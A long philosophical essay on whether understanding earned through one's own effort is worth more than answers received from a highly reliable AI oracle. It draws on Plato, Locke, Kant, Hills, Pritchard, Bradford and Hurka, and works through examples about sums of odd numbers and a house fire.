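# Earned understanding and answers received from an AI oracle

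## Knowing an answer and understanding it, from Plato to the AI oracle

A person can know that something is true without understanding why. Most people know from a teacher or a book that the moon causes the tides, but many would struggle to explain why there are two high tides a day instead of one. Philosophers have drawn versions of this distinction since Plato, and it matters in practice when AI systems answer questions better than people do. If such a system became the best source on nearly everything, its users could hold more true beliefs than anyone before them and understand little of what they believed. Would they lose something worth having, and could explanations from the same system restore it? Both questions concern *earned understanding*, understanding that a person reached substantially through their own effort and ability.

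A small piece of arithmetic illustrates the distinction. Suppose two people, Karl and Ruth, ask an AI system for the sum of the first n odd numbers, and the answer is n squared. For example, 1 + 3 is 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 is 9. Karl knows that the system is reliable about this sort of thing, and he believes the answer. Ruth believes it too, but she also draws dots. She starts with one dot, which is a square with a side of one. To make a two-by-two square, she adds a dot beside it, a dot above it and a dot in the corner, which makes 3. To make a three-by-three square, she adds two dots along the side, two along the top and one in the corner, which makes 5. The L-shaped border around a square of side k always takes k + k + 1 dots, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on as k increases from 0. Adding the first n odd numbers therefore builds an n-by-n square, which contains n squared dots.

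Karl and Ruth now believe the same true thing, and either of them can add the first hundred odd numbers by squaring a hundred, but only Ruth can see why the total has to be what it is.

### Plato, Locke and Kant

Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, contains an early case of people in something like Karl's position. Socrates and the young mathematician Theaetetus are testing the proposal that knowledge is simply true opinion, and Socrates brings up the Athenian law courts. In the Perseus Digital Library's translation, he asks whether an advocate could teach the judges the truth about a robbery that had no eyewitnesses in the short time the court's water-clock allows. Theaetetus thinks the advocate could only persuade them. If he persuades them of what really happened, the judges hold a true opinion "from hearsay" and reach the right verdict without knowledge, so Socrates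 concludes that knowledge and true opinion differ.

It is less clear what the judges lack. The water-clock suggests that a longer trial might have taught them. But Socrates also says that one can know the facts of the robbery only by having seen it, in which case a longer trial would not help. A modern reader will probably object that a juror who hears good evidence about who took the purse does know who took it, in any ordinary sense of the word. Part of the difficulty is the Greek word *epistēmē*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, the dialogue analyses *epistēmē* and not some generic notion of knowledge. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, points out that many translators render the word as "understanding", and he cites the jury passage as an early suggestion that understanding does not pass from one person to another by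 testimony. On that reading, Plato need not be denying that the judges have ordinary knowledge, although a robbery is an odd example of something one understands.

A few lines later, Socrates retells a theory that fits better, one he claims to have heard as if in a dream. It holds that someone who cannot "give and receive" a rational explanation of a thing has no knowledge of it, even if his opinion is true. This describes Karl well, but we can't assume it is Plato's settled view, since Socrates immediately starts to find fault with the theory and the dialogue ends without a definition of knowledge.

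In the *Meno*, Plato shows someone partway between knowing an answer and understanding it. In the translation on MIT OpenCourseWare, Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks an enslaved boy who has never been taught geometry for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy first doubles the side, which gives an area of sixteen instead of eight. He then tries three, which gives nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together into one large square and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, so the tilted square is made of four halves of two square feet each, for a total of eight. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. The length of that diagonal is the square root of eight, which no whole number or fraction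 equals, so the boy's numerical guesses were bound to fail. He finally answers by pointing at the diagonal.

Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and has only asked questions. Anyone who reads the exchange will notice how much work the questions do, since for long stretches the boy's part is to agree. What Socrates claims for the result is more careful, though. The boy now has true opinions that have stirred in him "as if in a dream", and he will know the matter as precisely as anyone only after answering the same questions many times and in many ways. Assenting once to each step does not get him there. (Plato's own explanation of how the boy could do this at all is that his immortal soul is recollecting what it learned before birth, and Socrates declines to vouch for every part of that.)

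Later in the same dialogue Socrates compares two guides on the road to Larissa, a town in Thessaly. One knows the way. The other has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about it, and gets his party there just as well. This raises the question of why anyone should prize knowledge above true opinion, which philosophers now call the value problem. Socrates answers that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend walked off unless somebody bound them. An opinion is held in place by "the tie of the cause", an understanding of why it is true. Karl's belief about the odd numbers lacks this tie, so a confident friend might well talk him out of it by saying that the rule breaks down somewhere past a thousand. Ruth understands why the rule holds, so she would ask the friend which border had the wrong number of dots.

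Locke was harsher about borrowed opinions in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He wrote that other people's opinions leave us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. He thought we could no more know through other people's understanding than see through their eyes. Nobody called Aristotle knowledgeable for blindly adopting someone else's views, Locke argued, and people who take Aristotle's views on trust don't become knowledgeable either. He compared such beliefs to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to use it.

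Locke is talking about the sciences and what he calls rational and contemplative knowledge, where he thinks a person has only as much as he "really knows and comprehends". As a claim about all knowledge, this would be much too strong, since it would mean that hardly anyone knows their own date of birth. But it is plausible if he is describing understanding. His comparison to fairy money also implies a testable prediction, that a borrowed belief should be of no use when its owner tries to apply it to a new problem.

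In the essay "An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Immanuel Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without guidance from another, and he blames it on laziness and cowardice. He lists the conveniences that keep grown people immature: a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me, a doctor who decides on my diet. With these at hand I need not think, so long as I can pay. Kant nowhere suggests that the book is wrong or that its reader fails to know what is in it, and a very well-informed person could be immature in his sense. His worry is what becomes of somebody who never has to think, while Locke's was the quality of the beliefs a person takes over from others, so an AI system that explained everything perfectly to a willing listener might satisfy Locke but not Kant.

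### Testimony and deference

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for any statement that somebody takes as a reason to believe what it says, whether the source is a neighbour, an encyclopedia or a machine. People learn most of their history, science and geography this way, and almost all contemporary epistemologists agree that testimony can give them knowledge. They disagree about when a hearer has the right to believe it.

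The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Their opponents, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless something indicates that it is false. Small children are a problem for reductionists, because a three-year-old learns from her parents long before she could have checked their record. Another problem is the traveller in a strange country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel and, it seems, properly believes the answer. The problem for Reid's followers is that their view seems to permit gullibility. Suppose aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their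 friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it looks irrational because she has no reason to trust it either.

Both camps can accept Karl's reliance on the system if he has tested it on questions whose answers he can check himself, such as the sum of the first ten odd numbers. His position gets more awkward as the questions get harder. Once a system is better than every human at some subject, nobody can check its hardest answers directly. People have to extrapolate from the easier ones or wait to see whether the answers work in practice, for example whether a bridge stands. That may well be enough for knowledge, since people rely on human experts in much the same way. If testimony is evidence, a reliable machine can supply it. On a minority view, though, testimony works because the speaker vouches for the claim, not because it is evidence, and it is doubtful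 that a machine can vouch for anything.

*Deference* is narrower than listening to testimony. A person defers when she holds a belief because a source holds or states it, and not because of the reasons for it. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), a paper by the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills, describes a contrasting case in which a hearer already has strong evidence for a claim when somebody asserts it. The assertion adds some support, but the other evidence far outweighs it. Ruth is in that position once she has drawn her dots. We can tell Karl and Ruth apart by imagining that the system withdraws its answer. Karl would rightly give up his belief, whereas Ruth would conclude that the system had made a mistake.

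### Understanding why, objectual understanding and grasp

*Understanding why* means grasping the reasons that make something true well enough to explain them and apply them to new cases. For example, a person can understand why a building collapsed or why the odd numbers add up to squares. *Objectual understanding* means grasping how the parts of a whole subject, such as organic chemistry or New York City, fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* illustrates the lack of it with a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little.

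Hazlett suspects that this distinction reflects grammar more than a difference in kind. It is hard to imagine someone who understands the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains but has no idea why or how the Comanche dominated them. He is probably right about single events, but understanding a whole subject differs at least in scale. Ruth understands why one pattern in the odd numbers holds, and she could understand fifty such patterns one at a time without seeing how they are related. People who get their answers question by question could easily end up in the same position.

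Both kinds of understanding depend on *grasp*, the hold on reasons and connections that separates understanding something from merely accepting a statement of it. In the standard illustration, from the epistemologist Duncan Pritchard, someone knows that a house burned down because of faulty wiring but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Many philosophers would say that he knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why.

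Hazlett is not convinced that ordinary speakers would put it like that. The man might just as naturally admit that he doesn't *really* know why the house burned down, or claim that he does understand why (it was the wiring) and just doesn't get how the fire started. Hills has written that "you know why but you don't understand why" sounds perfectly natural to most people, and Hazlett replies that it would be interesting to test this. He has a point about the words, but everyone in the dispute can describe the man's situation, whatever they call it. An AI system could put Karl in the same situation by adding one line to its output: "because each odd number is the size of the border that turns one square into the next". Karl could memorize that line and recite it on request, so somebody would have to see what he can do with it to find out whether he has grasped it.

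### Six abilities and a question about cubes

Hills has given the most explicit account of what such a person should be able to do. In "Understanding Why" (2016) she starts from somebody who believes a fact and correctly believes that a certain reason is why it holds. If this person understands, then in suitable circumstances they can do six things:

1. follow an explanation of the fact that someone else gives;
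2. explain the fact in their own words;
3. draw the conclusion that the fact holds, starting from the reason;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, starting from a similar reason;
5. supply the right reason when they start from the fact;
6. supply the right reason for a similar fact.

The first two are close to what Socrates called receiving and giving an account. The fourth and sixth take the person beyond the original case, and a new question can reveal them. Suppose Karl and Ruth put the system away and somebody asks them for the equivalent list for cubes, one that begins with 1 and whose first n members always add up to n cubed.

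Karl knows only the surface pattern of the rule. The numbers that add up to squares go up in twos, so he guesses that the numbers that add up to cubes go up in threes: 1, 4, 7, 10. But 1 + 4 is 5, and the second cube is 8. The boy in the *Meno* made the same sort of mistake when he doubled the side.

Ruth asks what she has to add to a cube to get the next larger cube. If the cube is k blocks on a side, she can lay a slab of k × k blocks on each of three faces that meet at a corner. That leaves three gaps between the slabs, each k blocks long, and a one-block gap at the corner. Altogether she adds 3k² + 3k + 1 blocks. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, that comes to 1, 7, 19 and 37, which sum to 64, or four cubed. Adding the next number, 61, gives 125, or five cubed.

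| Hills's ability | Karl, with the rule only | Karl, with the rule and a memorised reason | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an explanation | Probably, if someone draws the dots | Probably, if someone draws the dots | Yes |
| 2. Explain in own words | No | No, he can only repeat the sentence | Yes |
| 3. From the borders to the rule about squares | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| 4. From the shells to a rule about cubes | No | No | Yes: 1, 7, 19, 37 |
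| 5. From the rule about squares to its reason | No | In form, from memory | Yes |
| 6. From 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64 to its reason | No | No | Yes |

With a memorised reason, Karl can get through at least part of an examination on the original rule. The cube question reveals that he doesn't understand the rule, but only because he has to answer without the system, which would have printed 1, 7, 19, 37 in a second. This is why an *unaided transfer test*, a test on new problems that people take with the system switched off, is useful.

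Such a test still provides only evidence of understanding. Someone might find the right list by subtracting each cube from the next (8 − 1, 27 − 8, 64 − 27) without picturing a shell. If they did this as a trick, they may not understand much. But if they saw that a running total of the gaps between cubes must be a cube, they have an explanation as good as Ruth's, and it also works for the odd numbers, which are the gaps between squares. An examiner who looks only at the final list can't tell which explanation a person has grasped, if any.

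Philosophers also disagree about what these abilities are. Whether understanding why reduces to ordinary knowledge of facts is among the most debated questions in the field, according to Morita's *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (2024). Hills denies that it does. Sullivan, in *Understanding: Not Know-How* (2018), replies that constructing explanations and drawing conclusions take the same kind of cognitive abilities as ordinary knowledge of facts and have little in common with practical skills. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), finds Hills's list of abilities too narrow for the moral case, partly because it leaves no room for what people learn from their own experience. If Sullivan is right, Ruth may simply know more than Karl, whereas on Hills's view she has something other than knowledge of facts. This disagreement bears on the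 separate dispute over whether telling can convey understanding. On either view Ruth has something that Karl lacks, and he could have gone on citing the rule for years without anyone noticing the difference.

### Three kinds of AI oracle

The word "oracle" comes from the literature on controlling advanced AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They concluded that a superintelligent system restricted in this way might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. For the subject of understanding, the restriction matters less than the quality of the answers, so *AI oracle* here means a system that answers questions more reliably than any human, whether or not it gives reasons. A sensible person will often defer to such a system.

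The effect on the person's understanding depends a good deal on what comes with the answer. A *bare-answer oracle* outputs only "n squared", which leaves its user where Karl was at the start. Ruth can still find the reason, and more easily than the first person who wondered about odd numbers, because she knows which pattern she is trying to explain.

An *explaining oracle* outputs the answer together with reasons that people can follow. It might draw the borders, or print a line of algebra that expresses the same reasoning, n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Either one explains why the total is a square, even if the system reached its answer another way, because the explanation depends only on facts about numbers. But people may not follow the reasons they are given. Karl may scroll past the drawing, or nod at it and just memorize the caption.

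An *opaque oracle* also gives reasons, but nobody can follow them. For example, its proof of a harder theorem might run to millions of lines. A separate program confirms every step, but no mathematician can extract an idea from the proof. The theorem is then *verified but not understood*: people have good grounds to think it correct, but no one can explain why it holds. This is somewhat better than having a bare answer, because the checking program is independent of the oracle, so people no longer have to trust the oracle, and somebody may one day make sense of the proof. Until then, mathematicians understand the theorem no better than Karl understands the result about odd numbers.

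One system can be all of these on different questions, and even on the same question for different people. The line of algebra above is an explanation for anyone who remembers how to multiply out a bracket. A seven-year-old can't follow it, though she could probably follow the dots.

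## Whether understanding is a good distinct from knowledge: the debate since 2003

In the *Meno*, Socrates answers the value problem by saying that knowledge is stable, while true opinions are easily lost unless something ties them down. This answer is less convincing for people who have an AI oracle. If a friend talks Karl out of his belief about the odd numbers, Karl can recover it in seconds by asking the system again, so he has little need to tie it down as long as he can always ask.

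The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's modern version of the problem, which fits Karl even better. A good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from a machine that usually makes bad ones. Reliability matters when choosing a machine, but it adds nothing to coffee already made. If true beliefs are like coffee, a true belief from a reliable source is no better than the same belief from a lucky guess. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.

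One good reply comes from J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis. They argue that if reliability adds nothing to a true belief because the truth is already there, it should also add nothing to a false belief, because the truth is missing anyway. Together with other plausible premises, this implies that justification never makes a belief epistemically better, which is hard to accept.

In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig granted that knowledge is more valuable than mere true opinion. He thought it was harder to show that knowledge is more valuable than everything else that falls short of it. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that she knows the time, because she was right by luck. Theories of knowledge therefore include a condition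 that excludes this kind of luck, and Kvanvig couldn't see what was valuable about meeting that condition. He concluded that epistemologists should study understanding instead.

For Kvanvig, people understand a subject when they grasp how their beliefs about it fit together, and most of those beliefs have to be true. He thinks understanding differs from knowledge because it comes in degrees and luck doesn't destroy it. His example is someone who can correctly answer any question about the Comanche dominance of the southern plains. Even if her information is true only by accident, Kvanvig thinks she understands the subject, because she has the facts and sees how they fit together.

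Berit Brogaard objected that Kvanvig unfairly compared understanding a whole subject with knowing single facts. Knowing a whole subject, such as organic chemistry, also involves seeing how the facts fit together. If we compare understanding a subject with knowing that same subject, understanding is no longer obviously better.

### Pritchard's argument from achievement

Duncan Pritchard agreed with Kvanvig that understanding has the special value that people attribute to knowledge, but for a different reason. In 2010 he gave an argument that we can put like this:

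1. Achievements are valuable for their own sake.
2. Understanding why something is so is always an achievement.
3. Knowledge often is not an achievement.
4. So understanding why is always valuable for its own sake, and knowledge can't get the same value in the same way.

Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, quotes Pritchard's case for the first premise. Pritchard thinks that if you could choose between merely succeeding at something and succeeding in a way that makes it your own achievement, with no practical difference between the two, you would prefer the achievement and would be right to. He doesn't think this holds for every success due to ability, since picking up a mug of tea is one. In his view, the valuable kind of achievement requires overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability.

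The third premise relies on cases of testimony. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. She gets the right directions and so knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the person who told her.

Pritchard's fire case adds understanding to the comparison. In his version, a father who understands why the house burned down tells his young son that faulty wiring was the cause, but the boy can't see how faulty wiring could start a fire. According to Pritchard, the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, and he hasn't achieved much either.

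Pritchard's second fire story is meant to show understanding without knowledge. A homeowner asks a fire officer why his house burned down and hears that it was the wiring. He doesn't realise that everyone else nearby in a fire officer's uniform is an impostor who would have told him something false. According to Pritchard, the man understands why his house burned down but doesn't know why, because it was luck that he asked the real officer.

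This story is weaker than the one about the boy. Pritchard modelled it on a well-known puzzle about a man who looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. Philosophers used to widely agree that this man doesn't know he is looking at a barn. But in one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, over 80% of participants said he does, and in another, most professional philosophers said the same. If they are right, the homeowner probably knows about the wiring too.

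The second premise has attracted the most objections, and it seems unlikely to survive them. Whiting imagines walking past his failing lettuces and noticing slugs on the leaves. He immediately understands why they are failing, although he has overcome no obstacle and used hardly any ability. Pritchard could define "significant" ability loosely enough to include noticing slugs, but then it would probably include picking up the mug as well.

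Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, make the same complaint using the example of a woman called Lauren. She works out why a theory in physics needs eleven dimensions, and she also works out that her tumble-dryer stopped because it was unplugged. She understands why in both cases, but only understanding the physics is an achievement in Pritchard's sense.

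Whiting has a more general objection, which would apply even if all understanding were hard-won. Whether something is an achievement depends on how it came about. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but sitting on the summit isn't, even if the only way to get there was to climb. So the value of achievement could at most explain why it is good to *come* to understand something, not why it is good to go on understanding it. Whiting admits that this objection is not decisive, and he doesn't deny that understanding is valuable, but he thinks we should look for another explanation of its value.

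Carter and Gordon think the special value of understanding belongs to objectual understanding, a rich understanding of a wide subject, and that we mistakenly attribute that value to every case of understanding why something happened. They compare a novice fire officer with a leading expert on the chemistry of combustion. Both understand why a particular house burned down. The novice spotted the faulty wiring, which his course covered in the first few days, but he can say little beyond the fact that faulty wiring causes fires. The expert can say how the fire would have gone under different conditions, and she can easily fit new evidence into what she already grasps.

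This seems closer to the truth than Pritchard's version, and it implies that people who rely on an oracle stand to lose something different. A person loses little by letting a machine work out that the dryer is unplugged. If Carter and Gordon are right, the worrying case is a person who has asked a thousand such questions about electricity and still has no overall understanding of how it works.

Even if understanding isn't always an achievement, the boy in the first fire story still seems to lack something. Tanigawa (2025), in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, accepts that understanding can be easy and knowledge hard, and explains the boy's case by distinguishing two kinds of justification. Knowledge requires a reliable link to the truth, which the boy has through his father. Understanding requires that the belief be justified by the person's own standards, and the father's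 grounds don't carry over to a child who lacks the background to make sense of them.

One difficulty with this proposal is that people's standards can be low. Karl might memorise a sentence about borders and squares and feel satisfied with it. If satisfying his own standards were enough, he would understand the rule about the odd numbers, but he plainly doesn't.

### The case for reduction

*Reductionists* hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and that people who understand either know more or know things that are better connected. On this view, the father and the boy differ only in what they know. Both know that the wiring caused the fire, but the father also knows that a bad connection gets hot, that hot things ignite wood, and so on.

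Reductionists differ on the details. Paulina Sliwa, in "Understanding and Knowing" (2015), identifies understanding why something is so with knowing why it is so. A defender of this view can deny that the boy in the fire case has knowledge without understanding. By a relaxed standard, he knows why the house burned down and understands it a little, while by a strict standard he neither understands nor really knows why. Hazlett's doubts about how ordinary speakers would describe the case support this response.

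In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), the philosopher of science Kareem Khalifa argues that understanding improves as a person grasps more of the network of correct explanations, and as their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge of those explanations. This addresses Kvanvig's point about degrees, because a person can know more or less of a network even if they either know or don't know each fact in it.

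Stephen Grimm argued in 2006 that the sort of luck that destroys knowledge also destroys understanding, so Kvanvig's lucky expert on the Comanche would lack both. He later treated understanding as knowledge of causes, but not as belief in a list of propositions about them. Someone who has this knowledge can see how changing one thing would or wouldn't change another. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, called the proposal ingenious but rejected it.

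False theories are a problem for all of these views. Catherine Elgin points out that no actual gas behaves exactly as the ideal gas law describes, but the law helps scientists understand real gases. Since nobody can know something false, she argues that scientific understanding is not just a stock of known truths. A reductionist can reply that scientists know some related truths, for example that many gases behave nearly as the law describes under ordinary conditions. But some useful fictions in science may have no related truth that could replace them in this way.

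Hills rejects reduction for another reason. In "Understanding Why" (2016), she argues that a person who understands has a kind of intellectual know-how, made up of six abilities involved in following, giving and extending explanations. She thinks someone can know that one thing is the reason for another without this know-how. On her view, we should no more expect people to explain fires and draw inferences about them after memorising true statements about fires than we expect them to swim after memorising true statements about swimming.

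Some philosophers, however, think that know-how is itself knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows of some way that it is a way for her to ride it. If they are right, Hills could be correct about the know-how and reductionists could still count it as knowledge. Carter and Pritchard answer with the example of a guitarist who tells an amateur how to play a difficult riff. The amateur now knows that this is the way to play it, but he may still be unable to, and he would have something more valuable if he could.

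### Two readers and one list

We can test these views on two people who accept the same statements. Suppose that an oracle investigates a house fire and prints this for Karl and Ruth:

1. A loose connection in the wall resisted the current that flowed through it.
2. Current that meets resistance gives off heat.
3. The heat at the connection set fire to the wood beside it.
4. A fuse cuts off the current when the current gets too high.
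5. The house had a working fuse.

Both of them believe all five statements and can recite them. Somebody then switches the system off and asks why the fuse didn't save the house. Karl has no idea, but Ruth reasons that resistance limits current, so the loose connection wouldn't have raised the current above its normal level. The fuse therefore didn't blow, even though one spot in the wall was getting hot enough to burn.

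A reductionist will say that Ruth knows something Karl doesn't, namely that a loose connection doesn't raise the current. The oracle can print that as a sixth statement. But then somebody asks whether the fire would have started if everything on that circuit had been switched off. Ruth says no, because without a current there would have been no heat. Karl needs a seventh statement to answer. The reductionist can go on like this indefinitely, because the oracle can supply whatever knowledge Karl turns out to be missing.

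However, Ruth worked out the sixth and seventh statements herself from the first five, and it's doubtful that another statement could supply the ability to do that. Lewis Carroll made a similar point in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise.

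The reductionist's best reply is probably to deny that Karl and Ruth believe the same things. Hazlett notes that believing what a sentence states differs from believing that the sentence is true, and that acquiring the concepts a difficult claim requires can take work. If Karl can't see that a resistance would hold current back, he may not have the concept of resistance at all. He trusts that the first sentence is true, much as someone might trust a sentence in a language they can't read.

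That is plausible for the fuse, but not for every case. Karl knows what odd numbers and squares are, and he has no trouble with the statement that each odd number is the size of the border that turns one square into the next. He could have every concept he needs and still fail to see why the total is n squared. Cases like this suggest that understanding is more than knowing a long enough list of facts. They don't refute Grimm, who never thought the relevant knowledge was a list. He and Hills disagree partly about whether Ruth's ability to see what depends on what counts as knowledge, but we don't need to settle that to work out what an oracle's users lack.

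For the oracle, the important question is whether understanding reduces to knowledge of *statements*. If it does, enough answers add up to understanding, provided that they include answers about what depends on what and that people take them in and remember them. A patient user could get there even with an oracle that gives reasons only when asked, and an explaining oracle would just be quicker. If it doesn't, no number of answers guarantees understanding, though plenty of people who hear many answers about electricity do begin to see how it works. On Hills's view, the answers help to bring this understanding about but aren't what it consists of, so another person could receive all the same answers without gaining it.

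### Understanding on lists of goods

Someone could accept everything that Kvanvig claims and still wonder whether people who understand things have better lives. Pritchard (2024), in *Understanding and veritism*, distinguishes the two questions. A belief can be good from a purely intellectual point of view, in roughly the way that a painting can be good from an aesthetic one, and this leaves open how much it matters in life. (He also defends the idea that truth is the fundamental intellectual good, and suggests that people who really care about truth will want to understand. If an expert gives them an answer that they know is correct but that makes no sense to them, they should keep inquiring.)

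Theories of well-being address this question as it applies to people's lives. *Objective-list theories* hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them, and most of the well-known lists include knowledge. Derek Parfit's example list in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and the awareness of true beauty. Thomas Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* (2011) defends a list of pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and love.

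W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists four things that are good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, pleasure in proportion to virtue, and knowledge. It is not a list of things that are good for somebody, though later writers on well-being often start from it. To support including knowledge, Ross asks us to imagine two universes with equal amounts of the other three goods. People in one of them have a far greater *understanding* of the nature and laws of the universe, and he thinks nobody could doubt that this one is better.

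Ross lists "knowledge" as a good, but his argument is about understanding. He was aware of the difference. He thinks knowing an isolated fact, such as the number of storeys in a building, is somewhat better than not knowing it, but worth much less than knowing a general principle or a fact that one sees as following from such a principle. Hurka ranks knowledge in a similar way, giving the most weight to general truths that explain many others.

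An oracle makes it important whether the good is knowledge or understanding. Imagine a population that gains ten thousand true and well-sourced beliefs per person over twenty years, but whose members can explain much less than their parents could. Their lives have gone better in this respect if the good is knowledge and every known fact counts equally, but worse if the good is understanding. If both are goods, the comparison depends on how many answers make up for one lost explanation, which none of these authors specifies. Ross and Hurka would probably say the parents were better off in this respect if the losses were in subjects like physics or history, since they give principles more weight than stray facts. Even a reductionist could agree, because understanding can be the most valuable part of knowledge.

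Hurka's list may also count understanding twice. If understanding is valuable because it is an achievement, as Pritchard argued, it already falls under "achievement" and shouldn't have its own entry. If the value lies in the state itself, as Ross's comparison suggests, understanding needs its own entry, and people who gained it easily would have the good too.

Comparisons like Ross's are weaker evidence than they may seem. He stipulates that the two universes contain equal pleasure, but this is hard to keep in mind while imagining people who understand the laws of nature, because they could cure more diseases and would probably enjoy what they understood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* treats it as fairly uncontroversial that we care about goods like these for their practical value, and says only that we "perhaps" also care about them for their own sakes. An AI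 oracle might provide the practical value without the understanding, since it could find the cures whether or not anyone understood them. Readers who still prefer Ross's first universe after imagining an oracle in both have a better reason to count understanding as good for its own sake.

Parfit also suggests a compromise, on which things like knowledge are good for someone only if that person both has them and strongly wants them. On that view, Karl may have lost nothing if he has never wondered why the odd numbers behave as they do. But the view also implies that an oracle that made people less curious would reduce the good they could get from understanding, even if it explained everything perfectly.

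## Whether understanding is worth more when it is earned

Ross's two universes differ in how much their inhabitants understand, and he doesn't ask how they came to understand. The German dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing thought searching for truth mattered more than possessing it. In 1778 he imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only a lasting drive to seek it, on the condition that Lessing would always err. Given the choice, Lessing would humbly take the left hand and leave the pure truth to God. Quotewise has the whole passage. WIST, a site that traces quotations, places the sentences before the choice in *Eine Duplik*, a pamphlet from a dispute over the truth of the Bible.

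Lessing values the search for truth above its possession for two reasons. He thinks a person's worth lies in the honest effort to reach the truth, not in having it. He also thinks searching enlarges our powers, whereas possession makes us "inactive, lazy and proud" (translation quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophical and Theological Writings*).

One of these reasons can hold without the other. If searching matters because it strengthens our powers, a God who can hand over all truth could presumably hand over the powers too. If the effort itself is what counts, it counts even for someone who never finds the truth. Lessing's choice is also an odd example of earned understanding, because it comes with the condition of erring forever, and a person who always errs never earns any understanding. Most people who like to work things out for themselves hope to get them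 right in the end. We need to know whether someone who reached an understanding by searching has anything better than someone who was given the same understanding.

### Why a difficult success might be worth more

The philosopher Gwen Bradford wrote a book on this kind of value, *Achievement* (2015), and summarized it in *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016). On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that ends in a product, which the person brings about competently. The product can be worthless. Being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, but the first ascent of Everest was a great achievement. The process must be difficult, so reaching the summit by helicopter would be hardly any achievement. Difficulty also varies from person to person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most adults.

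The competence condition excludes flukes. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) gives the example of a lottery, which is extremely hard to win, but no one thinks the winner has achieved much. Bradford doesn't require that the process would usually succeed, though. The development of penicillin involved plenty of luck, and the people who developed it still deserve the credit.

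But people spend much of their lives avoiding difficulty, so Bradford needs to explain why it would make anything better. She relies on perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising the most characteristic human capacities. Reason is the usual example, and she adds the will. Difficult activities exercise the will a great deal, and activities done competently exercise reason.

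Her account doesn't support Pritchard's claim that understanding is always an achievement. She denies even that knowledge is an achievement. Achievement requires competence, and competence requires knowledge, so if knowledge were an achievement, it would always require prior knowledge. The same circularity seems to be a problem for the claim that all understanding is an achievement, but it doesn't stop someone from achieving a particular piece of understanding. To find out why a theorem holds, a person needs to know how to test small cases and draw diagrams, but doesn't need to understand the theorem already.

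Hurka, whose list of goods includes both knowledge and achievement, used games to argue that difficulty has value. He started from Bernard Suits's definition, in which players pursue a goal under rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, and accept the rules because they make the game possible. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but may not carry it there. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka argues that this makes success difficult, which is one source of value. A second source is that the golfer chooses the game for its difficulty, the property that makes it good. Since the goal is trivial, all of the value lies in the process.

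John Tasioulas replied in the other half that the main good in games is play, not achievement. This would suit Lessing better, because someone who errs forever achieves no understanding on Bradford's account or Hurka's, but he might greatly enjoy playing with ideas. *Games and the Good Life* points out that Tasioulas and Hurka both make room for both goods, which narrows their disagreement.

Hurka and Bradford also measure difficulty differently. Bradford measures it by how intense the effort is and how long it lasts, while Hurka gives more weight to how complex the task is and how much skill and ingenuity it takes. In a possibly embellished story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, his teacher told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Young Gauss answered almost at once, because 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make fifty pairs of 101, or 5,050. Imagine a classmate who found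 the same trick after struggling all afternoon. If we measure difficulty by effort, the classmate achieved more and Gauss perhaps achieved nothing, but they did equally well if we measure it by ingenuity.

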